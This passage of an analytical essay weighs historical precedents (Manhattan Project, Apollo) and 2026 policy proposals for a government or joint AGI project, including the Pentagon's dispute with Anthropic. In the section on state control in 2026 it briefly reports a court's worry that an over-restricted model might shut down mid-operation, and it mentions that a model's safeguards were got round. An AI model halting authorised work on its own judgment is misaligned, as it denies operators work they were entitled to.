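# Manhattan, Apollo, Intelsat and Airbus as models for a government or joint AGI project

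## What is the choice between absorbing AI labs and contracting with them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as skilled people, though authors set the threshold differently. Most of what a government would need to build it is in private hands. A few companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable models; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They employ the researchers, hold the models, and own or rent the computers. A project run by one state or several could absorb the labs, so that the government or the project employs their staff and owns their computers and models. Or it could contract with them, paying them to do specified work on agreed terms while they remain separate companies.

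Governments have done both with other technologies, and four cases come up often in the argument about AI. The Manhattan Project was the US Army's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, much of it in plants that the government owned and companies such as DuPont ran. In the Apollo programme, NASA, the US space agency, landed people on the Moon in craft that private companies built under contract. Intelsat began in 1964 as an international body whose member countries jointly owned a network of communications satellites. Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership of French and German aircraft makers, backed by their governments, to build airliners that could compete with American ones.

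### Four questions and five forms

The names of such arrangements are a poor guide to how they work, so it helps to ask of each who decides when work starts and stops, who owns the facilities, who employs the people, and who keeps the result.

For AI, the plant is data centres full of specialised chips, plus the power to run them. The result is mainly the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are a file, and anyone who copies them has the model. The government and the lab could therefore both keep the result, with the government holding one copy while the lab went on selling access to another.

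The loosest arrangement is an ordinary contract, in which the state specifies the work and the company does it with its own staff and equipment. Because nobody knows in advance what research will cost, the state can use a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, which repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee set beforehand. In a consortium, two or more organisations work on one coordinated project. In a joint venture, several parties own the undertaking and share its costs, control and returns. Votes are often weighted by how much each member invests or uses the service. At a government-owned, contractor-operated site, the state owns the site and a company or university runs it. Nationalisation transfers a private company, or the relevant part of it, to the state.

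| Form | Who starts and stops the work | Who owns the plant | Who employs the people | Who keeps the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | The state orders and can cancel; the company can decline | The company | The company | Depends on the terms |
| Consortium | The members, by agreement | Each member owns its part | Each member | The members, as agreed |
| Joint venture | The owners, through a board or a vote | Usually the venture | The venture or its owners | The venture, and through it the owners |
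| Government-owned, contractor-operated | The state | The state | The contractor | Usually the state |
| Nationalisation | The state | The state | The state, or a company it owns | The state |

State control increases roughly from the top row to the bottom. A consortium or joint venture need not include a state, and a government with a small share in a venture may have less say than one that is a company's biggest customer.

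Two of the columns, employment and plant, are also harder to fill for AI than they look. A state can take over a company and still lose the staff. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes this point about China, whose government has far more leverage over private firms than Washington has. It argues that a nationalised lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. The Cairo Review also expects a handful of cloud companies, which rent out computing on a huge scale, to share in effective control over frontier models. If a lab trains on rented machines, a state that absorbs it gets the researchers and the weights, but the machines still belong to someone else.

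### Control without ownership

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted "soft nationalization", in which the US government would gain control over frontier labs through one policy lever after another while mostly leaving their ownership unchanged. They argued against expecting a single government takeover, the usual picture of nationalisation.

Private American labs lead the field. The argument is that the US government will want more control over them as their models improve, because advanced AI will matter a great deal for national security and the government treats military and technological superiority as a top priority. Cheng and Katzke list thirteen groups of levers it could use, each running from ordinary regulation to something close to command. Some concern oversight and management of the labs. Others limit what a lab may develop,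 whom it may serve and how much computing it may use, or cover staff, secrecy and cybersecurity. Shareholdings and special taxes are another kind.

This argument rests on the claim that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government wants only certain kinds of control. Suppose it wants to use a model for cyber operations and keep the weights away from China. Security rules and guaranteed access would achieve both. Owning the lab's consumer chatbot business would be very expensive and add very little. Cheng and Katzke point to the industry's more than $1 trillion of private funding, and to labs that would be hard to separate from parent companies such as Google.

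Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, holds a similar view. Ufberg reports in *What AI nationalization could really look like* that Hammond finds an outright purchase implausible, partly because the leading companies now cost so much and partly because the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. He thinks the government is much more likely to use procurement rules, military contracts, export controls and pressure from the White House.

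These objections are mostly about cost, law and custom, and they would carry less weight with an alarmed government. A government that believed AI far beyond human ability was close, and might be catastrophic, would probably find a way past the shareholders and the lawyers. (Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast a state project on roughly these grounds.) Cheng and Katzke concede that total nationalisation could happen, but they argue that politicians are unlikely to go from regulation as usual to a takeover within a couple of months. They expect politicians to spend some years on weaker measures first, and say that whether a takeover follows will depend largely on how well those work. That seems right if AI progresses slowly enough to give them those years, but the argument is much weaker if it doesn't.

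The Cairo Review describes such a path in three stages. The first is visibility, through mandatory reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, which gives the government a say over certain training runs and releases. The third is operational integration, with classified development, secure facilities and government-directed allocation of capacity. Formal nationalisation becomes a serious option only if those stages disappoint, or after a crisis. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, likewise expects nationalisation to begin with equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government purchasing, and thinks seizure is unlikely in most democracies.

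Along that path, the answer to the first of the four questions changes most. The state gains a say over when work starts and stops, while the company still owns its plant, pays its staff and holds its weights. Absorbing and contracting are therefore the ends of a range, and a lab could move a long way along it without any single event that people would call a takeover.

"Soft nationalisation" is a loose term, though. Charles Jennings, an AI strategist whom Ufberg interviewed, wants experts to review the most powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. Companies would still build, own and sell their systems, as drug companies do. If that counts as soft nationalisation, so does the United States' long-standing regulation of its pharmaceutical industry. It seems better to say which of the four answers has changed, and by how much.

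### State control in 2026

The choice is now a practical one in the United States. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the 1950 Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms. Over the following months Senator Bernie Sanders and the journalist Spencer Ackerman each called for public ownership of AI companies. The White House has taken a milder approach with its September 29 Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

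The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a contract can break down over permitted uses alone. Anthropic's models already ran on classified networks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, would deal only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) describes a meeting on February 24 at which officials gave the company until that Friday to comply. If it didn't, they might invoke the Defense Production Act or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product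 as essential.

Using the act would have combined contracting with absorption. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* relays an account by *Fortune*'s AI editor, in which the law lets the president name critical goods for which businesses must accept government contracts. *Fortune* called its possible use here "a sort of soft nationalization" of Anthropic's production pipeline. The arrangement would formally still be a contract, and the company would keep its plant, its people and its weights. But it would lose the right to refuse, which is much of what separates a contractor from a government department.

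In March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. By mid-October Anthropic had asked for a rehearing (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The power to blacklist a supplier gives a customer a lot of leverage, but a project that needed one particular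 lab's model could not get it this way.

The US government has also restricted access to a model without owning the lab that made it. An executive order in June created a voluntary 30-day process for labs to show the government new models before release, and explicitly rejected licensing. Separately, according to The Cairo Review, the government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, citing a way round the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly raised the alarm, while Anthropic said the problem was limited. Nobody had settled beforehand who had the authority to decide, and officials, labs and cloud companies seem to have improvised.

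The word "nationalisation" covers different proposals for ownership. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares (Fortune, 2026). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to split them, which partly addresses the worry about labs entangled with their parent companies. The companies would still own the data centres, employ the staff and hold the model weights. With half the shares, the commission could block a decision that needs a simple majority but could not force one through. The bill would therefore give the public a dividend and the power to block some decisions, but it would not by itself give the state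 an AGI project.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take over the AI companies without compensating their owners. He contrasts this with the large sums France paid in its nationalisations of the 1980s, and proposes using the Defense Production Act. As *Fortune* describes it, that law compels companies to accept contracts, which is well short of confiscating them. But he is right to focus on compensation. Sanders's office values the public's half at about $7 trillion, so a government paying the market price for the whole would need about $14 trillion.

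A third proposal would avoid the high price by waiting. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose nationalizing the two companies if investors turn away from them (this is Nathan Sanders, not the senator). A lab that investors had abandoned should be cheap to buy, but its best people might have left by then.

Some on the right are also interested in public stakes. President Trump has raised the idea of government equity in leading labs, and his administration already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel; Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans for the turnabout. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to any such co-ownership, arguing that officials would end up choosing which firms to support and which technical solutions get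 developed. This objection has force against running the whole AI industry this way, but less against a single project with one goal, where choosing the technical approach is the managers' job.

### What a precedent can settle

People on several sides of this argument appeal to history. *Fortune*'s AI editor, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, correctly describes the Manhattan Project and the space race as "government-funded and largely government-directed". But a state can fund and direct work in plants whether or not it owns them, so this description doesn't settle whether to absorb labs or contract with them. Jennings compares AI with nuclear energy and the atomic bomb, and proposes a regulator. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

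A precedent can show that an arrangement is possible. If a government has once owned a secret plant while a company ran it, that combination is workable in principle. A precedent can also suggest where an arrangement tends to fail, such as when partners who pay unequal shares have to agree on a decision. But it can't prove that the arrangement suits AI, because that depends on whether the conditions that made it work are present again, such as who had the expertise at the start, whether the product had other buyers, and how easily someone could copy it.

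These four projects are also a biased sample, because people cite them partly for having succeeded. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb, Apollo reached the Moon, Intelsat built its network and Airbus became one of the world's two big makers of airliners. A government cannot learn from these successes how often projects organised in the same way have failed.

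## Was the Manhattan Project a government takeover, and does it fit AGI?

The Manhattan Project did not take over any companies. When the US Army took charge of the bomb effort in 1942, there was no atomic industry to nationalise, only research in university laboratories. The Army created the industry by buying land, paying for plants and hiring companies and universities to build and run them. It did use force against landowners, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes within weeks to make room for the site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. But the companies worked under contract, and the Army had to persuade the most important of them to take part.

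Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had been supervising construction of the Pentagon, ran the project from September 1942. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, compares his organisation to a large construction company. It bought sites, awarded contracts, hired people and ordered materials. Unlike such a company, it put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes, in secret. By the end of the war, Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion.

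### Who built the plants and who ran them

A bomb needed either uranium rich in a rare form called uranium-235, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor makes from ordinary uranium. Nobody knew in 1942 which route would work, so Groves paid for several at once.

| Site | Task | Who built it | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | DuPont | DuPont |
| Oak Ridge, Y-12 plant | Separating uranium with magnets | Stone & Webster | Tennessee Eastman |
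| Oak Ridge, K-25 plant | Separating uranium as a gas | J. A. Jones, to a design by Kellex | Union Carbide |
| Oak Ridge, X-10 plant | Making trial amounts of plutonium | DuPont | University of Chicago, then Monsanto |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | Army Corps of Engineers | University of California |

The state owned all of these sites, so the arrangement was government-owned, contractor-operated. Before the war the military had mostly either run its own factories or bought from companies that owned theirs. Some earlier arrangements had mixed the two, such as armour plants that the navy financed. But according to *Supplying the Nuclear Arsenal*, a history of America's plutonium reactors, it was new for universities to go on operating federal laboratories under contract.

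Los Alamos came closest to being absorbed into the government. The Army planned to run it as a military laboratory, with the scientists as commissioned officers. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists whom the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, was eager to recruit, thought a military chain of command was unsuited to research. Groves and the science administrator James Conant then promised in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. Bacher joined on condition that he would resign if it became military, which it never did. Even during a world war, with the president's backing, the Army could not simply put the physicists in uniform. A government that wanted to make today's AI researchers civil servants would have less to threaten them with, and the researchers could earn far more elsewhere.

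### DuPont's contract

The scientists who had worked out how to make plutonium had never built a factory. They and Groves thought Stone & Webster, the Army's first choice of builder, was too inexperienced for the job. So Groves turned to DuPont, a chemical company big enough to design, build and run the whole plant.

DuPont had good reasons to hesitate. Critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War, and it did not want to be called that again. It also knew nothing about reactors, and stressed its "complete inexperience in the field" in a September 1943 contract document, the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. The plant was meant to produce about a pound of plutonium a day, when the world's total output until then had been about four-millionths of a pound.

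DuPont asked the government to compare the other routes to a bomb first, and supplied three of the five members of the committee that did so. In December 1942 the government asked DuPont again. The company again said it was reluctant, but the government insisted, and DuPont signed a preliminary contract on December 21.

DuPont's fee was one dollar, on work that eventually cost about half a billion dollars. The government repaid all of DuPont's costs, including overheads, and covered any losses. DuPont gave up its patents. The government also took possession of everything the plant produced, which suited DuPont because much of it was dangerous waste. The staff remained DuPont employees on company salaries, which were 150 to 250 percent of government pay for similar work. DuPont could leave nine months after the war ended.

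The Army therefore decided what to build and owned the result, while DuPont kept its staff and could leave. It left Hanford in 1946, when General Electric took over. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont had vowed to stay out of the bomb business, but agreed in 1950 to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb on the same one-dollar terms. The sources disagree about when DuPont received its first dollar. Time put the payment in 1950, after a long wait for the contract to end. Groves, in a memoir passage posted on the blog Isegoria, recalled that the government paid soon after Japan's surrender, and that auditors then asked for thirty-three cents back because the contract had not yet run out.

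### The xenon poisoning

What an experienced contractor added became clear in September 1944, when the first Hanford reactor started up and then stopped by itself.

The reactor was a huge block of graphite with horizontal tubes that held slugs of uranium, with cooling water flowing past them. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms or turn uranium into plutonium. Physicists use *k* for the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Everything in the reactor that absorbs neutrons lowers *k*, and the Hanford design had only about one percent to spare.

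John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, worried that the fragments of split atoms would absorb too many neutrons. He calculated that the reactor could tolerate a fragment with a capture cross-section (a measure of how readily an atom absorbs neutrons) of up to about 150,000 barns. The highest value then known was about 50,000 barns, so the design looked safe.

In *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the DuPont chemist recalls telling the company's manufacturing director that the reactor would probably fall short of its design power of 250 megawatts. To provide a margin, he and a colleague, George Graves, proposed raising the number of fuel tubes from 1,500 to 2,004. Some of the Chicago scientists objected that this was too cautious. By then, the shielding blocks for the tubes were also almost ready to ship.

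The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on September 26. Operators held it at low power, but as they raised it to 9 megawatts, the reaction faded and stopped. The cause was xenon-135, a fragment with a cross-section of about 3.5 million barns, more than twenty times Wheeler's limit. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the xenon decayed while the reactor was off, the reaction restarted, and the xenon built up again. Fuel in the spare tubes gave the reactor enough extra neutrons to overcome the xenon. The first irradiated slugs came out on Christmas Day, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on February 2, 1945. Babcock was certain that the plant could not have made plutonium at the planned rate without the extra fuel.

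The scientists share the credit for the extra tubes. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Graves pressed for them at Wheeler's urging. DuPont had also preferred to cool the reactors with helium, until it concluded in February 1943 that the Chicago laboratory's water-cooled design was better. The two sides did not enjoy working together. Eugene Wigner, the physicist behind the water-cooled design, complained that DuPont had delayed the project by four months, and offered to resign. Still, DuPont acted on a physicist's worry and added five hundred tubes because it habitually left room for error and had the authority to insist on it.

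A frontier lab both does the research and runs the huge computing jobs that turn it into a product, so a government would have no obvious DuPont to bring in, except perhaps the cloud companies that already build the data centres. If the government merged the labs into one project, it would also lose some of the outside checking that helped at Hanford.

### What a "Manhattan Project for AI" would be

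People who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI seldom propose that the government seize AI companies, though the phrase suggests it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as AI as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains. It proposed broad multiyear contracting authority for the executive branch, with money for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its top priority rating, which would compel companies to fill those orders first but leave them in private hands.

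In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He says the government might literally nationalise the labs but wouldn't have to. He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the cloud companies, the labs and the government.

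His main reason is security. He doubts that any private company could protect model weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. He also thinks that chief executives should not command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow once AI began to speed up its own development. He insists that he is predicting a government project more than recommending one, and he is not confident that the government would run it well.

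Both versions borrow the Manhattan Project's urgency and scale, but not its government ownership. The Army owned Hanford, whereas companies would presumably own most of the data centres under the Commission's plan. Aschenbrenner says his project would be unusually private for something he compares to weapons of mass destruction.

### Rivals, command and the rest of the world

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object that an open American bid for dominance would provoke America's rivals. They say such a project depends on China accepting permanent inferiority, or the risk of a catastrophe, without acting to prevent it. They think China would be more likely to sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, striking data centres.

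Aschenbrenner would accept much of this. He wants defences against sabotage and attack. He also wants to offer other countries, including undemocratic ones, a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence programmes. A rival would struggle to believe that offer while America was building the superintelligence it feared. But the objection doesn't really depend on who owns the project. A private lab with a long lead would look just as dangerous to Beijing, particularly if the American government could requisition its model.

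Gibbons objects to the nuclear comparison for a different reason. A nuclear weapon does harm when a leader decides to use it, whereas an AI company's chief executive can release a model that does harm much later, when many other people misuse it. She still thinks the comparison is a useful warning about giving one person too much power, and cites the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. This is awkward for Aschenbrenner, who wants the state's "sane chain of command" to replace chief executives, because on the nuclear model that chain also ends with one person. He relies on courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders to restrain that person, and suggests Senate confirmation for the project's leaders. The Manhattan Project had much weaker checks. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of it, and Harry Truman learned of it after he became president.

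In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies build AGI under government rules and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies. He points out that an American-owned project would give no stake to the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere.

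He estimates this roughly with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to 1, when one person holds everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people hold equal shares and everyone else holds nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so a project they all owned equally would score about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. Nobody measures that figure directly, so he starts from 0.89 for wealth in general and raises it because financial assets are more concentrated.

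The calculation favors the state project by treating every American as an equal owner, but disfavors it by assuming that foreigners get nothing. If the project paid just 5% of its returns equally to everyone on Earth, and the rest equally to Americans, the same arithmetic would lower its figure to about 0.91, level with share ownership. Bostrom's argument is stronger on influence, because receiving a payment doesn't give anyone a vote. But in his illustration some founders' shares carry 1,000 votes each, so control of the company could be distributed far more unequally than its profits.

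Bostrom's plan also depends on the host government keeping its word. He admits that AGI companies could be more tempting to seize than defence contractors, and suggests placing data centres in several countries to make seizure harder. An alarmed government might well break its promise anyway.

### How well the comparison fits

The government was the only legal buyer of plutonium, so DuPont gave up no sales by handing it over, and it had a large chemical business to return to. A frontier lab sells its models to the public and to other companies, and those sales help pay for the next model. A state project would have to replace that income or let the sales continue, with the security problems they bring. Aschenbrenner answers that civilian uses can come later, as they did with nuclear power and with the airliners Boeing developed from its bombers. With AI, though, the civilian business came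 first, and it gives the labs bargaining power that a pure arms maker lacks, as Anthropic showed when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

The Army also knew roughly what it was buying. The specification changed considerably, and in 1943 Oppenheimer reported that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimates had suggested. But the project had a clear test of success, which it passed when the device exploded in July 1945. AGI has no agreed test, and a lab that met one author's threshold for it would go straight on to a better model. DuPont could plan to leave after the war because its job had an end, whereas an AI contractor could be tied in for as long as the technology kept improving. The AI contractor's exit terms would therefore matter more than DuPont's did.

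The two cases differ most in secrecy. Scientists had published the discovery of nuclear fission in 1939, but the industrial methods were developed almost entirely in secret under the Army. Many plant workers learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Modern AI developed in public, through published papers and models that anyone can download, and its experts work for competing companies in several countries. Aschenbrenner is right that the leading labs now keep their most valuable methods to themselves, so a project could still protect its newest ideas and its weights, but it couldn't make the rest secret again. The Manhattan Project's own secrecy also failed where it mattered most, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing information to the Soviet Union throughout.

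Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI is funded mainly by private money. Aschenbrenner converts $6,000 of research money from around 1940 into about $135,000 today. At that rate, the project's $2.2 billion comes to about $50 billion, and probably somewhat less, because prices rose during the war. Cheng and Katzke cite more than $1 trillion in private funding for AI, which is at least twenty times as much. In 1943 the government could offer things that no company had. It lent Oak Ridge almost 15,000 tons of Treasury silver when copper ran short, and by the end of the war the site was using a seventh of the country's electricity. AI companies can raise their own capital, so they have more use for what only a state can supply, such as protection from foreign spies and first claim on scarce chips and power. A government can provide all of that under contract.

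## Does Apollo show that a government can direct companies by contract?

Apollo shows that a government can direct companies by contract, at least while it employs people who can check their work. NASA spent most of its money outside the agency and left the contractors' staff on company payrolls. It still decided what the companies would build and by when, and it sometimes took their products apart to check that they were built properly.

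NASA's annual budget grew from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965, or 5.3% of federal spending, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, part of a NASA history reproduced on the American Spacecraft website. The same share of today's federal budget of about $7 trillion would be roughly $370 billion a year. During the 1960s NASA spent 80 to 90% of its budget on contracts. Its own staff peaked at about 36,000, while companies and universities had more than ten times as many people working on its programmes.

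### What NASA bought

More than 500 contractors worked on Apollo, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*. These were the main ones:

| Contractor | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| Boeing | First stage of the Saturn V rocket |
| North American Aviation | Second stage, the rocket's main engines, and the command and service modules that carried the crew to the Moon and back |
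| Douglas | Third stage |
| IBM | The rocket's instruments |
| Grumman | The lunar module, which landed |
| MIT | Design of the spacecraft's guidance system |

Companies did most of the work in their own plants, though Boeing assembled the first stage at Michoud, a NASA-owned factory in New Orleans. NASA also owned the finished craft. Apollo was therefore mostly ordinary contracting, with limited use of the Manhattan Project's government-owned, contractor-operated model.

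To coordinate this work, NASA borrowed a method from the military's missile programmes. It gave one office, under the Air Force general Samuel Phillips, authority over design, purchasing, testing and construction. The managers treated cost, schedule and reliability as linked, so that fixing any one of them put pressure on the others. President Kennedy had set the date, and nobody wanted to economise on reliability with astronauts on board, so costs rose. A government racing China to AGI might also fix the date, and would then have to accept higher costs or a less reliable system.

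### The rocket team NASA absorbed

NASA did absorb one important group in 1960, the Army's rocket team in Huntsville, Alabama, led by Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany. More than 4,000 people transferred to NASA, and their new Marshall Space Flight Center had a third of the agency's employees by the end of the year.

The transfer of von Braun's engineers to NASA is a weak precedent for absorbing a frontier lab. They already worked for the government, so NASA had no shareholders to pay and nobody had to switch to a civil servant's salary. But the transfer explains a lot about why the contracts worked. Although few of NASA's engineers built flight hardware, they needed to know as much as the people who did in order to supervise them.

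American Spacecraft describes a dispute over the second stage, which North American built in California and shipped to Huntsville for testing. After problems developed, von Braun's engineers took every stage apart and examined every piece, which was so slow that it threatened Kennedy's deadline. James Webb, who ran NASA, told von Braun to stop, because "We've got to trust American industry." At a meeting to settle the matter, one engineer held up a rag they had found inside a stage. The compromise was to spend 10% of NASA's funding on in-house expertise, partly so that the agency could keep checking its contractors.

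### North American and the Apollo 1 fire

By late 1965 North American was behind schedule and over budget on both the second stage and the spacecraft. Phillips led a two-week review of the company. NASA's *Phillips Report* (1965) found that North American had rescheduled one test article five times, delaying it by more than a year in total. The company's cost estimate for ten second stages had more than tripled, and NASA inspectors were catching many defects that its inspectors had missed. Phillips also thought the division doing the work had too many people and would do better work with fewer.

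NASA could not do much about this. The reviewers wrote that they did not mean to "dictate solutions", because North American's internal problems were for its own managers to solve. They recommended delaying a planned incentive contract for the second stage until the work was under control. For the spacecraft, any later incentive contract would depend on performance. George Mueller, who headed human spaceflight at NASA, added a furious letter to the company's president, which NASA has published with the review. He wrote that he had "absolutely no confidence" that North American would meet its commitments, and urged it to move out managers who were not contributing.

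Mueller also mentioned that the two NASA programmes made up 98% of the division's business, so NASA had about as much leverage as a customer can have. But NASA depended on North American too, since a new contractor would have had to start again with the deadline approaching. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy later suggested that the company may have felt NASA had no alternative once it had awarded the contract.

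On January 27, 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee. The cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and contained a lot of flammable material. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) gives an electrical arc near the floor as the most probable cause. The hatch opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove, but the fire used up the oxygen in about 25 seconds.

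The committee criticised the workmanship on the spacecraft, in which investigators had found a stray wrench socket. But NASA shared the blame, because it had approved the hatch, and neither it nor the contractor had classed the test as hazardous, even though NASA had commissioned research on fires in oxygen. A more obedient contractor would not have helped, because NASA had missed the danger too. NASA officials testified that the failings Phillips found had nothing to do with the fire. Brooke and Percy pointed out that the spacecraft had been on the production line during Phillips's review, but they did not conclude that there was a connection.

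NASA kept North American as the contractor, but it froze the spacecraft's design and stopped follow-on work from distracting the company. It also ordered a quick-opening hatch, severely restricted flammable materials, and set up a flight safety office independent of the managers responsible for the schedule. The first crewed flight slipped by about a year and a half, while NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost rose by only 2%.

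Congress had known nothing about the Phillips review, and apparently neither had Webb. Senators Brooke and Percy wanted NASA to report any large contract that was heading for a 15% overrun or whose contractor missed more than five major deadlines in a year. Congress made NASA appoint a safety panel to advise its administrator. A government that contracted for AGI would need similar rules, since its officials would have the same reasons to keep quiet about problems with a contractor they could not replace.

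### The Genesis Mission

The Trump administration began its Genesis Mission in November 2025. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes the mission as inspired by Apollo. The president's order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project.

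Its purpose is to apply AI to science, and the order does not mention AGI. The energy secretary must set up a platform that combines government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and must list at least 20 problems for researchers to work on. Companies can take part through cooperative research agreements, shared use of government facilities, and prizes. The order lets the secretary decide who will own the resulting inventions. It does not provide for contracts like NASA's with Grumman, in which the government orders a machine and pays a company to build it. The American Institute of Physics noted at the time that the order also committed no funding.

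In December 2025, 24 organisations signed agreements with the Energy Department. *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a memorandum that was only to "explore opportunities" for working together. The department set up a consortium in February 2026. Eleven companies had promised it $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). NASA paid IBM for the Saturn V's instruments, whereas GovCon Wire reports that IBM is now giving the Genesis Mission up to $50 million in access to quantum computers.

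Federal money also goes to companies. In July the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out commitments from more than 15 agencies, and Wilkinson found more companies than universities or national laboratories among the teams that won the first 278 awards. It is not clear how much of the federal money is new. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). In any case, a government has much less control over a company that donates computing time than NASA had over North American.

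Other writers want something closer to Apollo. Sebastien Laye, an economist, argues in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that the government planned and coordinated the Moon programme in detail, and that nobody does this for AGI. He proposes copying the 2020 programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. The government would set targets and tests, coordinate computing power and protect the labs from spies.

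In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, published in the Hamiltonian Journal, Benson Pham criticizes Genesis for having no mechanism to use the private sector's ability to build at scale. He wants an industry-led consortium modelled partly on SEMATECH, a research body in which fourteen American chip companies paid half of the $200 million annual budget and the Pentagon paid the rest. Pham's consortium would arrange power supplies and fund shared research, but it could not develop its own AGI products. The labs would still build AGI, so this is a plan for supporting them.

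Glickman, Kak and Myers West are suspicious of the comparison with Apollo. They argue that AI companies want unconditional government support, and that talk of Apollo makes any restraint on them look unpatriotic. This is a fair criticism of how people use the comparison, but Apollo itself is a poor argument for unconditional support, because NASA closely inspected what it bought.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

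As a model for directing AI labs, Apollo has the same weakness as the Manhattan Project. NASA was the only buyer for a lunar module, but AI labs have other customers and can turn the government down.

NASA also knew at least as much about rockets as its contractors did. In AI the best researchers mostly work for the labs, so a government would have to recruit its own equivalent of von Braun's team. It could probably afford to. If it followed the 10% rule on a $50 billion programme, it would have $5 billion to spend on expertise, enough to employ 5,000 people at $1 million each. Ordinary civil service pay would not attract many of these researchers, so Congress would have to allow exceptions.

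Inspection would be harder too. Von Braun's engineers could compare each part of a stage with a drawing, but there is no drawing of a trained model. Its developers choose the data and the training method, then test how the model behaves. An inspector who saw only the finished weights could easily miss something. Inspectors would therefore need access during training, and the contract would have to guarantee it from the start.

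### How often governments have contracted

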